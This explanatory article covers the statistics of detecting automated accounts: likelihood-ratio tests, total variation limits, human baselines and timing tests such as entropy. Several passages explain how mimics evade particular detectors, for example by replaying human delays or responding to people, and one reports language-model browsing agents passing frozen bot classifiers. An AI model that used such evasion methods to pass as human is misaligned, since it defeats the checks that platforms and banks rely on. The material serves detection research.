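# Can randomized mimicry make an automated actor statistically indistinguishable from humans?

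## The question stated as a statistical test

Bot detection means deciding from an account's recorded activity whether a person or a program operates it. An automated actor is a program that operates an account, whether or not it contains a language model. Many automated actors are easy to recognize because they act at fixed intervals or around the clock. A mimic is an automated actor that imitates human behavior, for instance by drawing its pauses and payment amounts at random from distributions that look human. Whether such randomized mimicry can make a program indistinguishable from people is a question about probability distributions, and much of the mathematics for it dates from the 1930s.

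A bank account's log might show a login at 09:14:03, a balance check at 09:14:11, a payment of 40 euros at 09:15:40 and a logout at 09:15:52. No single line can show that a program produced it, unless it records an action no person could perform, because either a person or a program might wait eight seconds after logging in. The difference has to lie in how often each pattern appears when people run accounts and when the program does. A detector is any rule that takes such a record and returns a score or a verdict of human or automated. It usually works from features, which are quantities computed from behavior, such as the delay between two actions or the size of a payment.

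### Two hypotheses and two errors

The null hypothesis is that a person produced the log, and the alternative is that an automated actor did. This form of test comes from *On the Problem of the Most Efficient Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Neyman and Pearson, 1933), which begins with a disagreement between the French mathematicians Joseph Bertrand and Émile Borel. Bertrand doubted that a test could be reliable if it rested on arguments like "these stars stand too close together for chance to have put them there". Borel thought it could, provided the statistician picked the right feature. Neyman and Pearson accepted much of Bertrand's objection. When a quantity varies continuously, each exact value has probability zero, so a test based on improbability alone would reject the hypothesis whatever was observed. The same problem arises with account logs, because the exact sequence of timestamps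 above is extremely unlikely if a person produced it, but so is every sequence that real people produce.

They gave up on certainty about the single case and looked for a "rule of behaviour" with good results in the long run. Such a rule rejects a true hypothesis no more than, say, once in a hundred times, and rejects a false one as often as possible. In detecting automated accounts, the first rate is the false-positive rate, the share of real people whom the detector calls automated. The second is power, the share of automated actors it catches at a given false-positive rate.

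The following example uses invented figures to define the remaining terms. Suppose the bank sees only one delay per account, the time between login and the next action, and sorts each delay into one of three classes.

| Delay after login | People | Program | Likelihood ratio (program ÷ people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 seconds | 20% | 30% | 1.5 |
| 2 to 20 seconds | 50% | 50% | 1 |
| Over 20 seconds | 30% | 20% | 0.67 |

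A detector that flags every delay under 2 seconds has a false-positive rate of 20% and a power of 30%. Few banks would accept accusing a fifth of their customers. A bank can lower the rate as far as it likes, for example by flagging only one in twenty of the short delays, picked at random. The false-positive rate then falls to 1%, but power falls to 1.5%. The bank has to choose the balance itself, because the theory can only show how to get the most power for a given false-positive rate. Neyman and Pearson compared this choice to Laplace's problem of how many judges' votes a court should require for a conviction, where the answer depends on whether the penalty is death or a fine.

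### Why the likelihood ratio is the best score

The last column of the table shows the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observed record if the program produced it divided by its probability if a person did. A ratio of 1.5 means the program produces delays under 2 seconds one and a half times as often as people do. The likelihood-ratio test flags the records with the highest ratios first and works downward until it reaches the false-positive rate the bank allows.

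Neyman and Pearson proved that no test has more power than the ratio test at the same false-positive rate, as long as the designer knows both distributions. The ratio test flags every record whose ratio is at least some cutoff c. If a rival test flags the same share of people, then the records flagged only by the ratio test have the same total probability among people as the records flagged only by the rival. Every record flagged only by the ratio test has a ratio of at least c, so its probability under the program is at least c times its probability among people. Every record flagged only by the rival has a ratio below c, so its probability under the program is less than c times its probability among people. The ratio test therefore catches at least as many programs as the rival.

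In the table, flagging short delays catches 30% of programs and wrongly flags 20% of people. At the same false-positive rate, flagging 40% of the middle delays catches 20% of programs, and flagging two-thirds of the long delays catches about 13%.

The guarantee depends on knowing both columns of figures, and in practice both are hard to obtain. The alternative may be any of several programs, and Neyman and Pearson noted that the best test against one alternative need not be the best against another. If the bank instead faces a slow program, with 10% short delays and 40% long ones, its rule of flagging short delays flags 20% of people and only 10% of programs, which is worse than flagging accounts at random. The human column is also uncertain, because people differ. Statisticians call the hypothesis that the account belongs to some person, without specifying what kind of person, a composite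 null hypothesis.

### How far apart the two distributions are

Even the best test can exploit only the differences between two distributions, and total variation distance (TV) measures how large they are. TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. In the table, the event "under 2 seconds" has probability 30% for the program and 20% for people. No other event has a larger difference, so TV is 0.1. Adding up the absolute differences in the rows and halving the sum gives the same number. TV ranges from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they never overlap.

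A limit on every detector follows almost at once. "The detector flags this record" is itself an event. Its probability under the program is the power, its probability among people is the false-positive rate, and by definition the two cannot differ by more than TV:

power ≤ false-positive rate + TV

A detector that flags some records at random obeys the same limit, because it is an average of detectors that don't. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) derives the inequality from a standard lemma of Lucien Le Cam's, which states that the false-positive rate and the miss rate add up to at least 1 − TV. With a TV of 0.1 and a false-positive rate of 1%, power is at most 0.01 + 0.10 = 0.11, so no detector can catch more than 11% of such mimics from one observation. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) does the same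 calculation for student essays, with a TV of 0.05 between the AI's writing and that of the nearest student, and gets a ceiling of 6%. By the same inequality, a bank that wants to catch 90% of mimics while accusing 1% of people needs a record over which TV is at least 0.89.

Eleven percent is an upper limit, and the best detector with a 1% false-positive rate catches the program in the table only 1.5% of the time. A different program with the same TV could reach the limit. Suppose 1% of people's delays and 11% of this second program's are under 50 milliseconds, and its other delays are spread in the same proportions as people's. TV is again 0.1, but by flagging only the delays under 50 milliseconds, the bank would catch the program 11% of the time and wrongly flag people 1% of the time. A strict detector works far better when the program often does something people rarely do than when it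 does something common slightly more often than people.

*Bounding Neyman-Pearson Region with f-Divergences* (Mullhaupt and Peng, 2025) states this in general form. Likelihood-ratio tests give the curve of best attainable trade-offs between the two errors, and the TV limit touches that curve where the cutoff on the ratio is 1. For the program in the table, this happens at a false-positive rate of 20%, where power is 30%, and for the second program it happens at a false-positive rate of 1%.

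Researchers often summarize a detector by its AUC, the area under the curve that plots power against the false-positive rate. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen automated record scores as more machine-like than a randomly chosen human one, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. For the program in the table, the best AUC is 0.575. Adding up the TV limit over all false-positive rates gives a ceiling of AUC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2, which is 0.595 for a TV of 0.1; Chakraborty and colleagues round it to 0.6. AUC can mislead because it averages over every false-positive rate, including those no bank would tolerate. The second program, with its occasional very short delays, has a best AUC of only 0.55, which makes it seem harder to detect than the first, but at a false-positive rate of 1% the bank catches it seven times as often.

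When TV is 0, power equals the false-positive rate for every possible test. A detector that flags 1% of people then catches 1% of programs, and its AUC is 0.5. Mullhaupt and Peng call the set of such tests the "line of ignorance", since flagging at random does equally well. But this holds only if the distributions are identical over everything the detector can observe. For example, a mimic might draw each delay independently with exactly the human frequencies, 20%, 50% and 30%, while people's short delays tend to come in bursts, so that after one short delay the next is short 60% of the time. The mimic then matches people on single delays but not on pairs, because two short delays in a row make up 12% of human pairs and 4% of the mimic's, and TV over pairs is at least 0.08. To leave every test at chance, a mimic has to match the joint distribution of the whole record, including the order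 of actions and how features depend on one another.

### Four meanings of "indistinguishable"

*A Statistical Turing Test for Generative Models* (Helm, Priebe and Yang, 2023) defines the difference between human and machine output relative to an evaluation context. For accounts, that context is the detector used and how much of the account's record it receives. A claim that a program is indistinguishable from a person therefore needs to specify both.

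The weakest claim is that a program passes one existing detector. Such a detector is frozen, meaning that its designers fixed it before the program was run against it. Passing it may show little more than that it was designed to catch something else. *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* (2026) took three classifiers that sort visitors into humans and conventional bots and tested them on a newer kind of visitor, agents that a language model steers through a web browser. The classifiers labeled 30.0%, 34.5% and 39.1% of these agents as human. *FP-Agent* (Wang, 2026) recorded people and seven AI browsing agents as they booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum on a website built for the study. The bot detection of Cloudflare, a large web-infrastructure company, recognized one of the seven agents.

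A much stronger claim is that a program passes a detector retrained on examples of that program. The browsing agents failed this test badly. Wang's detector, which used typing, scrolling and mouse behavior, recognized all seven. In *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, two features, one of them the rate of mouse events, were enough to catch every agent at every level of evasion tested, and at least 99% of the visitors flagged as agents were agents. Detection still worked when agents replayed real people's cursor paths, because the automation software left traces in how it carried out each action. If a retrained detector did fail, though, that would not prove the program indistinguishable from humans. Garland points out that a classifier with accuracy a on equal numbers of human and machine samples proves that TV is at least 2a − 1, while a classifier that does no better than chance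 may just be a poor one.

The other two meanings concern the observation window, the stretch of an account's history that the detector uses. A program may pass over a single session or over the account's whole history. The program in the table nearly passes over a single session, since the best possible detector classifies 55% of sessions correctly when half come from people and half from programs. A detector with the full history can compute anything it could compute from one session, so TV over the history is never smaller than TV over the session. A program that is indistinguishable over its whole history is therefore indistinguishable in every session and to every detector, frozen or retrained, that uses only that history, but a program can meet any of the weaker claims without meeting this one.

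### The two rival arguments

Research on AI-written text has produced two opposed answers to whether detection can work in principle. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) covers both, and both also apply to detecting automated accounts.

One argument is that long records and many features expose any imitation. An account supplies many observations. Chakraborty and colleagues give the example of a Twitter account with many posts, and argue that TV over the collection approaches 1 as posts accumulate unless the human and machine distributions are exactly the same. They regard exact equality as very hard to reach because people vary so much. Each further feature gives the bank another way to detect a difference. The bank needs only one reliable discrepancy, so the mimic has to get every feature right, in combination,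 for as long as the account exists.

The other position is that a good enough generative model can match whatever the detector checks. The TV limit applies to every detector, including those not yet invented, and the only way around it is to use a record on which people and programs really differ. But a model can learn human records like any other data. As it learns their joint distribution more closely, including long-range patterns and links between features, TV falls for all detectors at once. The mimic does not need a TV of exactly zero, because every account has a finite history. It succeeds if TV over that history is so small that the bank cannot catch many programs without accusing more customers than it is willing to accept.

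## Choosing the human baseline

The bank's invented table of delays had only one column for people. To fill it in, the bank needs a human baseline, the records of real people against which it compares a suspect account. Pooling the delays of many customers, the obvious method, produces a column that describes the group but may not fit any one customer. A 20% share of short delays could mean that every customer is quick a fifth of the time, or that a fifth of customers are always quick. These two populations look the same if the bank has one delay per account, but differ sharply if it has ten independent delays per account. About one account in ten million would have ten short delays in the first population, compared with one in five in the second.

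### How much people differ

Real populations lie between these extremes. Aledavood, Lehmann and Saramäki (2015), in *On the Digital Daily Cycles of Individuals*, used eight weeks of phone calls, text messages and emails from four datasets to compute how each person's activity was spread over the day. When they split each record in half, a person's second month was, on average, closer to that person's first month than to other people's records from the same period. Most of the individual patterns they plotted differed strongly from the group average, and they warn that reading the group's curve as the habit of its members is an "ecological fallacy".

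*Quantifying the Persistence of Daily Routines* (Luong and Aledavood, 2026) found the same for whole days, using data on sleep, movement and device use from 1,086 people. Eight types of day covered most of what people did, and an average person spent about 58% of days in two of them. Among American office workers, the mix of day types differed by 0.116 between the two halves of one person's record and by 0.148 between different people, on a scale where 0 means identical. The order of day types also differed less within one person's record (0.273) than between people (0.341). These gaps are statistically reliable but small. People differ too much for one column to describe them all, but many have routines similar to other people's, so a mimic has many people it could resemble.

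Pooling can also distort the feature being measured. Human activity is often bursty, with clusters of actions separated by long silences. *Circadian pattern and burstiness in mobile phone communication* (2011) reports a burstiness of 0.256 for the merged calls of a group of equally active phone users, but an average of 0.204 for the individual members. A detector that used 0.256 as the baseline for each account would be using a value too high for the average member of the group.

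### The composite null hypothesis

Because a composite null hypothesis covers a set of human distributions, the false-positive rate can be defined in two ways. The strict definition, which Shekhar (2025) uses in *Optimal Anytime-Valid Tests for Composite Nulls*, requires the rate to stay below the chosen level for every distribution in the set. The looser definition averages the rate over people. When forensic scientists don't know where a trace came from, they similarly average the likelihood over a population of possible sources, as *Reconciling common source, specific source, feature based and score based likelihood ratios* (2024) explains. Under the looser definition, a detector with an average rate of 1% might flag the same 1% of customers every time it runs.

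Under the strict version, a mimic need only resemble some plausible person. Shekhar starts from a known lower bound for tests that keep collecting independent observations until they have enough evidence, and that are certain to catch the program eventually. If α is the permitted false-positive rate, such a test needs on average at least

log(1/α) ÷ γ*

observations. Here γ* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the mimic and the nearest distribution in the null hypothesis. This divergence is the average amount that one observation from the mimic adds to the logarithm of the likelihood ratio.

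Suppose delays follow a normal distribution with the same spread for everyone, and the mimic's average is half a standard deviation from the average person's. Each observation contributes 0.125, and at a false-positive rate of 1% the bank needs at least 37 of them. But if some real customer is only a tenth of a standard deviation from the mimic, the contribution falls to 0.005 and the minimum rises to 921. If the mimic matches a real customer exactly, no number of observations is enough.

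### How a longer record convicts an innocent customer

A bank that tests accounts against the average person will accuse more real customers as it collects more data. Suppose the average delay after login is 10 seconds across all customers, but one customer averages 12. Each customer's delays have a standard deviation of 4 seconds, so this customer's average is half a standard deviation from the pooled average. Over 400 independent logins, the standard error of the customer's average is 4 ÷ √400 = 0.2 seconds. The customer's z-score, the distance from the expected average in standard errors, is therefore 2 ÷ 0.2 = 10. Chance alone produces a z-score beyond 2.6 in either direction about once in a hundred tests, and practically never produces one of 10.

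The arithmetic is right, but it shows only that this customer differs from the average person. Lazic (2010), in *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, describes the error as confusing the number of data points with the number of independent samples. In Lazic's example, a researcher draws two rats from a population with a mean of 50, measures each ten times, and tests whether the population mean is 50. Treating the measurements as 20 independent samples gives a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻⁷, so the researcher rejects a true hypothesis. Using one average per rat gives 0.287. Measuring the same two rats more times makes the wrong answer look more precise but adds nothing to what the researcher knows about other rats. Likewise, a bank with 400 logins from one account has a sample of one person.

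The remedy is to model two kinds of variation separately: how much customers' own averages differ from one another, and how much each customer's delays vary around that customer's average. If the first has standard deviation τ, the second has standard deviation σ, and the bank observes n delays, the right standard error for a randomly chosen person's average is

√(τ² + σ²/n)

The standard-error formula in *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect* has the same two parts, and a longer record shrinks only the second. If customers' averages have a standard deviation of 2 seconds, the standard error after 400 logins is 2.01 seconds, and the slow customer's z-score is 1.0. About a third of real people are at least that far from the average.

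| Logins observed | z-score against the average person | z-score allowing for differences between people | Share of real customers the first test flags at a nominal 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2% |
| 25 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 34% |
| 100 | 5 | 1.0 | 61% |
| 400 | 10 | 1.0 | 80% |

The example assumes fairly small differences between people, with an intraclass correlation (the share of total variance that lies between people) of 0.2. *Passively sensing smartphone use in teens* reports 0.58 for daily keystrokes and 0.51 for daily minutes of app use. These correlations are for daily totals rather than delays, but they suggest that the example understates the problem.

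### What the correction costs

The corrected test flags an average delay only if it is below about 4.8 seconds or above about 15.2. A mimic that keeps its average at 12 seconds will pass however long the bank watches, because many real people share that average and more data only makes the estimate of it more precise.

The amount of evidence the bank loses depends on how broad the null hypothesis is. *Anytime-valid t-tests and confidence sequences for Gaussian means with unknown variance* (2023) works out the case where people share a known average but may have any spread. For a mimic whose average is one standard deviation away, the evidence per observation falls from 0.5 to 0.35. By Shekhar's bound, the minimum number of observations at a 1% false-positive rate rises from just over 9 to just over 13, which a bank could easily collect. The loss becomes large when the null hypothesis also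 lets the averages vary.

That leaves structure within the record, such as the order of actions, how each delay depends on the last, and how steady the account's habits are. If a mimic drew a new persona each morning, its daily averages would vary more than one person's do. Keeping a single persona avoids this, but a program can also be too steady. Five experts who looked for a strong personal style among players of an online game found it in 27% of the human players and 50% of the bots.

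Language models can already generate records to suit a persona. In *PersonaLedger* (2026), a model produced transactions for invented people whose average monthly spending rose with education, peaked in middle age and increased from the frugal "survivor" to the "spender". Believable averages are enough to fool a detector that checks only averages, but they are weak evidence that any one person's sequence of payments would pass as human.

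Someone who runs many accounts also has to reproduce how much people differ from one another. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023), the human accounts had widely varying mixes of original posts, replies and reposts, while the botnet's accounts had similar mixes. *A CPU-Only Framework for Mining Collectively-Behaving Bots in MMORPGs* (2026) relies on the same contrast in online games and treats four or more characters as suspicious if their long-term movements closely match.

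### Separate baselines for groups of similar people

A bank can use a baseline for each kind of customer, as a middle option between one baseline for everybody and a separate one for each person. Chung, Park and colleagues (2015) tested this idea on a Korean online game in *A Behavior Analysis-Based Game Bot Detection Approach Considering Various Play Styles*, the source of the play-style comparison above. They sorted players into clusters by how they fought, collected items and moved, and trained a separate classifier for each cluster. Accuracy was higher than with a single classifier for everyone, rising from 94.27% to 96.20% with all 17 features and from 84.72% to 91.50% with the 12 simplest. It also became more even across play styles.

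Even the best version wrongly flagged about 4% of human players, a rate calculated from its published precision and recall. The bots were also easy targets, because the game's publisher sold them as an item and they didn't need to be disguised. Small groups are another problem. "Explorers", players who mainly enjoy discovering new places, made up 1.4% of the sample, and with the 12 simple features the classifiers did slightly worse on them than the single classifier had. A mimic can also choose which group to join, and will do best in one whose members vary a lot.

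### Accounts that are partly automated

Many accounts have both a person and a program behind them, unlike those discussed so far. *Who is Tweeting on Twitter* (Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues, 2010) called such accounts cyborgs. Some belonged to people who let a program post news or blog updates while they were away. Others belonged to companies that posted mostly by automatic feed but had employees answer customers. The researchers labeled thousands of accounts by hand as human, bot or cyborg, trained a classifier on the timing and content of posts and on account properties, and tested it on 1,000 new accounts of each kind.

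| Actual operator | Classified as human | Classified as cyborg | Classified as bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 949 | 51 | 0 |
| Cyborg | 98 | 828 | 74 |
| Bot | 0 | 63 | 937 |

The false-positive rate here depends on which accounts a website chooses to block. If it blocks both cyborgs and bots, it also blocks 5.1% of the purely human accounts. If it blocks only bots, it blocks none of the thousand human accounts, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.3%, but it misses 6.3% of the bots. These results probably overstate the classifier's accuracy, because the researchers discarded accounts that were hard to label and based their labels partly on posting devices and links, which the classifier also used. When applied to more than 500,000 accounts, the classifier labeled 48.7% as human, 37.5% as cyborgs and 13.8% as bots. A random sample of Twitter accounts used as a human baseline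 in 2009 would therefore have included many that were partly or fully automated.

A baseline of personal accounts would make an office team look abnormal, even if people wrote and sent every post themselves. In *Scaling-Laws of Human Broadcast Communication*, Tavares and Faisal (2013) tried to tell personal, corporate and automated Twitter accounts apart by timing alone. Personal accounts were busiest at 9 p.m., while corporate ones posted mainly in office hours, with a dip at noon. Their classifier separated personal from corporate accounts 84.6% of the time and sorted all three kinds correctly 75.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50% and 33%. In the three-way task, the hour of posting gave 70.6% accuracy, compared with 54.2% for the delay between posts, so a good part of what the classifier learned was whether someone was at work.

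The study was small, with 67 to 91 hand-picked accounts of each kind. It also illustrates the pooling problem. The classifier treated each account's posts, typically hundreds of them, as independent draws from one distribution for its class. If they had been, that many posts would probably have separated the classes almost perfectly. A quarter of its classifications were wrong, most likely because accounts of the same kind differ from one another.

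The bank can partly solve this problem for scheduled payments. A rent payment that leaves at the same minute each month looks automated, but the bank knows which payments are its own standing orders and can leave them out of the test. It can't do this when a customer's own software logs in and pays.

A detector that relies on the rate of mouse events, as the one in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* did, may also classify a blind customer who uses a screen reader and keyboard as a program. Age and health also affect timing. *Mobile Typing as a Window into Sensorimotor and Cognitive Function* describes a model that estimates a person's "behavioral age" from the timing of touches on a phone screen. *Burstiness of human physical activities and their characterization* (2022) cites evidence that the pauses between physical movements are distributed differently in people with depressive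 illness. A baseline of young, healthy people would make some older or ill customers look less human.

Customers have also begun to hand over whole tasks to AI agents. Half of Americans have bought something with the help of AI, and 24% of consumers would let an agent shop and pay, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (2026). At the British retailer John Lewis, the share of searches that came from AI agents rose from 0.3% to 2.5% in a year, according to The Straits Times' *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn*. In Banker & Tradesman's *AI Agent Shoppers Challenge Lenders’ Fraud-Fighting Tools, Experts Say*, a bank technology chief says that fraud tools track typing and mouse movement and block transactions that look automated. When a customer has authorized an agent, the tool can correctly detect a program and still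 block a payment the customer wanted. A group of banks has proposed requiring agents to disclose their part in a transaction, which would leave only undeclared programs to detect.

The bank can also test whether an account has more than one operator, as when a person and a program share it. *Likelihood ratios for changepoints in categorical event data* (Longjohn and Smyth, 2024) presents likelihood ratios for judging whether a log came from the account's owner alone or from the owner and someone else, as after a hack. This approach suits accounts that change hands, but it doesn't help when a program has run the account since it opened.

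### Whose records, and from when

The baseline should come from people who might plausibly hold the account, doing the same tasks as the automated actor. In digital forensics, the likelihood ratios for computer activity in *Quantifying the association between discrete event time series* (Galbraith, Smyth and Stern, 2020) likewise require a sample from "a relevant population". Detection studies don't always meet this requirement. The human sessions in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?* came from a captcha-solving dataset, while its AI agents carried out ten other web tasks, so part of the measured difference may come from the task. Wang avoided this problem by giving people and agents the same three tasks.

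Human habits also change. *Toward Temporal Realism in City-Scale Crisis Response Simulation using LLM Agents* (2026) compared the activity of 1,204 users before and after pandemic restrictions ended in December 2022. 86.5% were burstier during the pandemic than afterward, and the median difference in burstiness was 0.35, about seven times the gap between the merged phone users and their average member. All of these users had been selected for being bursty, so the shift may be smaller in other people. A detector tuned to pandemic records could still have mistaken a return to normal habits for automation.

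Individual differences can persist through such upheavals. Aledavood and colleagues also describe 24 people whose calls researchers tracked for 18 months as they finished school and moved on to university or work. Each person kept a distinctive daily rhythm. People can therefore remain recognizably different while the whole population drifts. A bank can follow the drift by updating its baseline, but each update adds unverified accounts, so this year's baseline may include, as a human, a mimic that passed last year's detector.

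## Testing the timing of actions

Once the bank has a human baseline, it can start with a single feature, the delay between one action and the next. Every account leaves timestamps, and a website can analyze them without reading any messages or payments. The simplest timing test reduces an account's delays to one number, and the strongest also uses their order.

### The coefficient of variation

The coefficient of variation (CV) measures how irregular the delays are, relative to their average length:

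CV = standard deviation of the delays ÷ mean delay

The coefficient of variation (CV) of the delays between actions is their standard deviation divided by their mean. A program that acts exactly once a minute has a CV of 0. If actions occur independently at a constant average rate (a Poisson process), the delays follow an exponential distribution and the CV is 1. People usually have a CV above 1 because they act in bursts. A detector based on the CV therefore flags low values.

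This test catches fixed timers and random timers with a narrow range. In *Measurement and Classification of Humans and Bots in Internet Chat*, Gianvecchio, Xie and colleagues found chat bots that waited a random time between 45 and 125 seconds before each message. If every delay in that range is equally likely, the CV is only 0.27. Other bots chose among delays of 40, 64 and 88 seconds, which gives a CV of 0.31 if the three are equally common.

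A program can pass this test by varying its delays more. Exponentially distributed delays have a CV of 1, and heavy-tailed delays, a few of which are many times longer than the typical one, can have a much higher CV. A program can even pass without any randomness. If it acts once a minute for ten actions, stops for eight hours and then repeats the cycle, its CV is about 2.9.

Chen, Jiang and colleagues, in *Identifying MMORPG Bots*, ran into this problem with network traffic from the online game Ragnarok Online. In stretches of 500 delays, human players averaged above 1, while most bots scored below 1. In longer stretches the bots tended to score above 1 too, so the researchers dropped the measure.

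### The minute and second of each action

Another test uses the clock time of each action instead of the delay. Many programs rely on a scheduler, software that starts jobs at set times such as the top of every hour. Zhang and Paxson published a test for such patterns in 2011. They argued, as Mittal (2014), in *Broker Bots*, recounts, that Twitter's limit of 1,000 posts a day also gives bots a recognizable rhythm, because they have to space out their posts to stay below it. People seldom watch the second hand, so their actions should fall evenly across the 60 seconds of the minute and the 60 minutes of the hour. The test, which Lundberg, Nordqvist and Matosevic (2018), in *On-the-fly Detection of Autogenerated Tweets*, also describe, measures departures from an even spread with the chi-square statistic:

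χ² = Σ (Oᵢ − Eᵢ)² ÷ Eᵢ

For seconds, Oᵢ is the number of actions in second i of the minute, and Eᵢ is the number expected from an even spread, one sixtieth of the total. If a person's actions are independent and evenly spread, χ² averages 59 and exceeds 87 in about one test in a hundred. Suppose an account has 600 actions, of which a scheduler sent 60 exactly on the minute and the other 540 are evenly spread. Second 0 then has 69 actions and every other second has 9, while Eᵢ is 10. χ² is 354, well above 87, so the test flags the account even though nine-tenths of its actions look normal.

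The statistic can also be suspiciously low. A program that acts every 61 seconds acts one second later in the minute each time, so after 60 actions it has used each second of the minute exactly once. χ² is then 0, which practically never happens by chance.

Shifting each scheduled action by a random amount of up to a minute evens out the seconds but leaves the minutes bunched. A random shift of up to an hour evens out both. The chat bots' random timers would also pass the chi-square test, because after several delays of 45 to 125 seconds a program is about equally likely to act at any second of the minute, but those bots are easy to detect by their CV. The program with the eight-hour pauses passes on CV but fails the chi-square test, since all its actions fall on the same second of the minute.

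The assumption that people's actions are spread evenly over time may not hold. Traders who log in the moment a market opens, or shoppers waiting for a sale at noon, would produce the same clusters of activity as a scheduler.

*Discovery and classification of Twitter bots* (Shevtsov, Antonakaki and colleagues, 2020) reports that Zhang and Paxson's sample contained 106,573 public Twitter accounts. Zhang and Paxson judged 16% of active accounts to be highly automated. Timing was less useful over short periods. Mittal compared hand-labeled bots and people among the most active Twitter accounts during five emergencies, including the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, and found that timing features did not help to tell them apart. One likely reason is that people also post rapidly during an emergency, and a few days contain too little of their usual rhythm to compare. A classifier based on account properties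 was right 85% of the time.

### Comparing the whole distribution

Two sets of delays can have the same CV and still look quite different. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares them at every length. If F(t) is the share of delays no longer than t, the test statistic is the largest gap between the account and the baseline:

D = max over t of |F_account(t) − F_baseline(t)|

The true gap D between two cumulative distributions cannot exceed their total variation distance (TV), because "the delay is at most t" is an event. For the three classes of delay in the bank's opening table, D and TV are both 0.1. With 100 independent delays, the measured D must exceed about 0.16 to be significant at the 1% level, and with 10,000 delays it must exceed about 0.016. But bursty human delays are not independent, so a bank that used these cutoffs would flag more than 1% of real people, even if every customer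 had the same distribution.

The longest delays between actions can be the most revealing. Discover's *Statistics catch Twitter bots in the act* quotes the abstract of Tavares and Faisal's study, which reports that the long delays of personal accounts follow a power law that differs from the pattern in corporate and automated accounts. Gianvecchio and colleagues also found a power law in the delays between people's chat messages. But the delays of one group of bots they studied also had a heavy tail, because those bots reacted to what people wrote.

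Entropy is another way to summarize a distribution. The detector sorts delays into bins and calculates

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of delays in bin i. H is 0 bits if every delay falls in the same bin, and it is highest when all bins are equally full. A timer with three possible delays can never score above log₂ 3, or 1.6 bits, while delays spread evenly over 256 bins would score 8. The result depends on how the designer draws the bins, and Gianvecchio and colleagues chose 256 because they considered this test more accurate with narrow ones. Wide bins can hide a timer's regularity, and with very narrow ones even an irregular person needs a long record to reach a high score.

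Entropy also does not depend on which bin holds which share of the delays. In the opening table, the program's share of short delays equals people's share of long delays, and vice versa. Both columns have an entropy of 1.49 bits, so the entropy test cannot distinguish them, although the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would with enough data.

Delays drawn uniformly from a range, or from an exponential distribution, generally fail a comparison with the full human distribution. Delays drawn at random from a collection of real human delays pass this comparison, as well as the CV and entropy tests.

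### The order of the delays

Drawing human delays at random destroys their order. The following invented sequences, in seconds, contain the same thirteen delays:

- **Person:** 3, 5, 4, 6, 90, 70, 120, 4, 3, 5, 80, 110, 95
- **Shuffled:** 5, 3, 110, 70, 4, 95, 90, 80, 6, 3, 5, 120, 4

The person's delays and the shuffled version have the same CV, Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic and entropy, since none of these depends on order. But the person works in bursts. If delays under 10 seconds count as short, then after a short delay the next is also short five times out of seven, and after a long delay the next is also long four times out of five. In the shuffled version, both proportions are three out of six, so knowing whether one delay was short or long doesn't help predict whether the next will be.

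Conditional entropy measures how uncertain the next delay remains once the detector knows the previous ones:

H(Xₘ | X₁, …, Xₘ₋₁) = H(X₁, …, Xₘ) − H(X₁, …, Xₘ₋₁)

The first term on the right is the entropy of runs of m delays, and the second is the entropy of runs one delay shorter. With m = 2 and two classes of delay, the result is 0.80 bits for the person and 1 bit for the shuffled copy. Thirteen delays are far too few to rule out chance, but the same difference over hundreds of delays would be strong evidence that the two sequences came from different sources.

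The shuffled sequence is less predictable than the person's, while a program on a fixed timer is more predictable. A detector that flags only low conditional entropy will therefore catch the timer but miss the shuffled delays. Catching both requires a lower and an upper limit on entropy, and the upper limit may also flag real customers whose delays follow little order.

Estimating conditional entropy from a short record creates a further problem. With five bins there are 125 possible runs of three delays, but a sample of 100 delays contains only 98 such runs. Many of them will occur just once. If a pair of delays occurs only once, the data contain only one example of what follows it, and the next delay looks perfectly predictable even if the sequence is random. Gianvecchio and colleagues used a corrected version that adds a penalty:

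corrected conditional entropy = conditional entropy + (share of runs of length m that occur only once) × H(X₁)

They calculated this for several values of m and kept the lowest result.

If people's delays depend on one another and the record is long enough, delays drawn independently from any distribution fail a conditional entropy test with upper and lower limits. A mimic passes if its delays depend on earlier ones the way a person's do. It can also pass by responding to people, because its timing then follows theirs.

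### Chat bots that passed one test and failed another

Gianvecchio and colleagues tried these measures on real bots. They collected 1,440 hours of logs from 21 Yahoo chat rooms in August and November 2007, then spent about 100 hours reading them to label users as human or bot, setting aside those they could not classify. The bots mostly advertised links. The researchers based the labels on the content of users' messages, so the labels did not depend on the timing they later tested.

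The entropy tests needed no examples of bots. The researchers set the cutoff at the score that about 1% of samples from the first half of the human logs fell below. They then divided the second half of all the logs into samples of 100 messages and counted any sample below the cutoff as a bot. They ran the tests on both message sizes and delays. The table combines their results for both months.

| Account | Samples | Flagged by delay entropy | Flagged by conditional entropy of delays | Flagged by size entropy | Flagged by conditional entropy of sizes |
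|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bots on a fixed timer | 172 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 74% |
| Bots on a random timer | 177 | 100% | 89% | 23% | 8% |
| Bots triggered by people's messages | 30 | 3% | 13% | 27% | 100% |
| Bots replaying people's phrases | 40 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| People | 1,713 | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.6% |

Random timers did almost nothing to hide the bots. The entropy test detected all 177 samples, and the conditional entropy test missed only 19. Those 19 were all from August, when some bots used a range of delays close to people's and sometimes produced sequences about as complex as human ones.

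Bots that waited for a person to write something, such as a question, were much harder to detect by timing. The entropy test flagged one of their 30 samples, and the conditional entropy test flagged four. They were easier to detect by the length of their messages, which they assembled from templates. The lengths varied enough to pass the entropy test most of the time, but successive lengths depended on one another, and the conditional entropy test flagged every sample.

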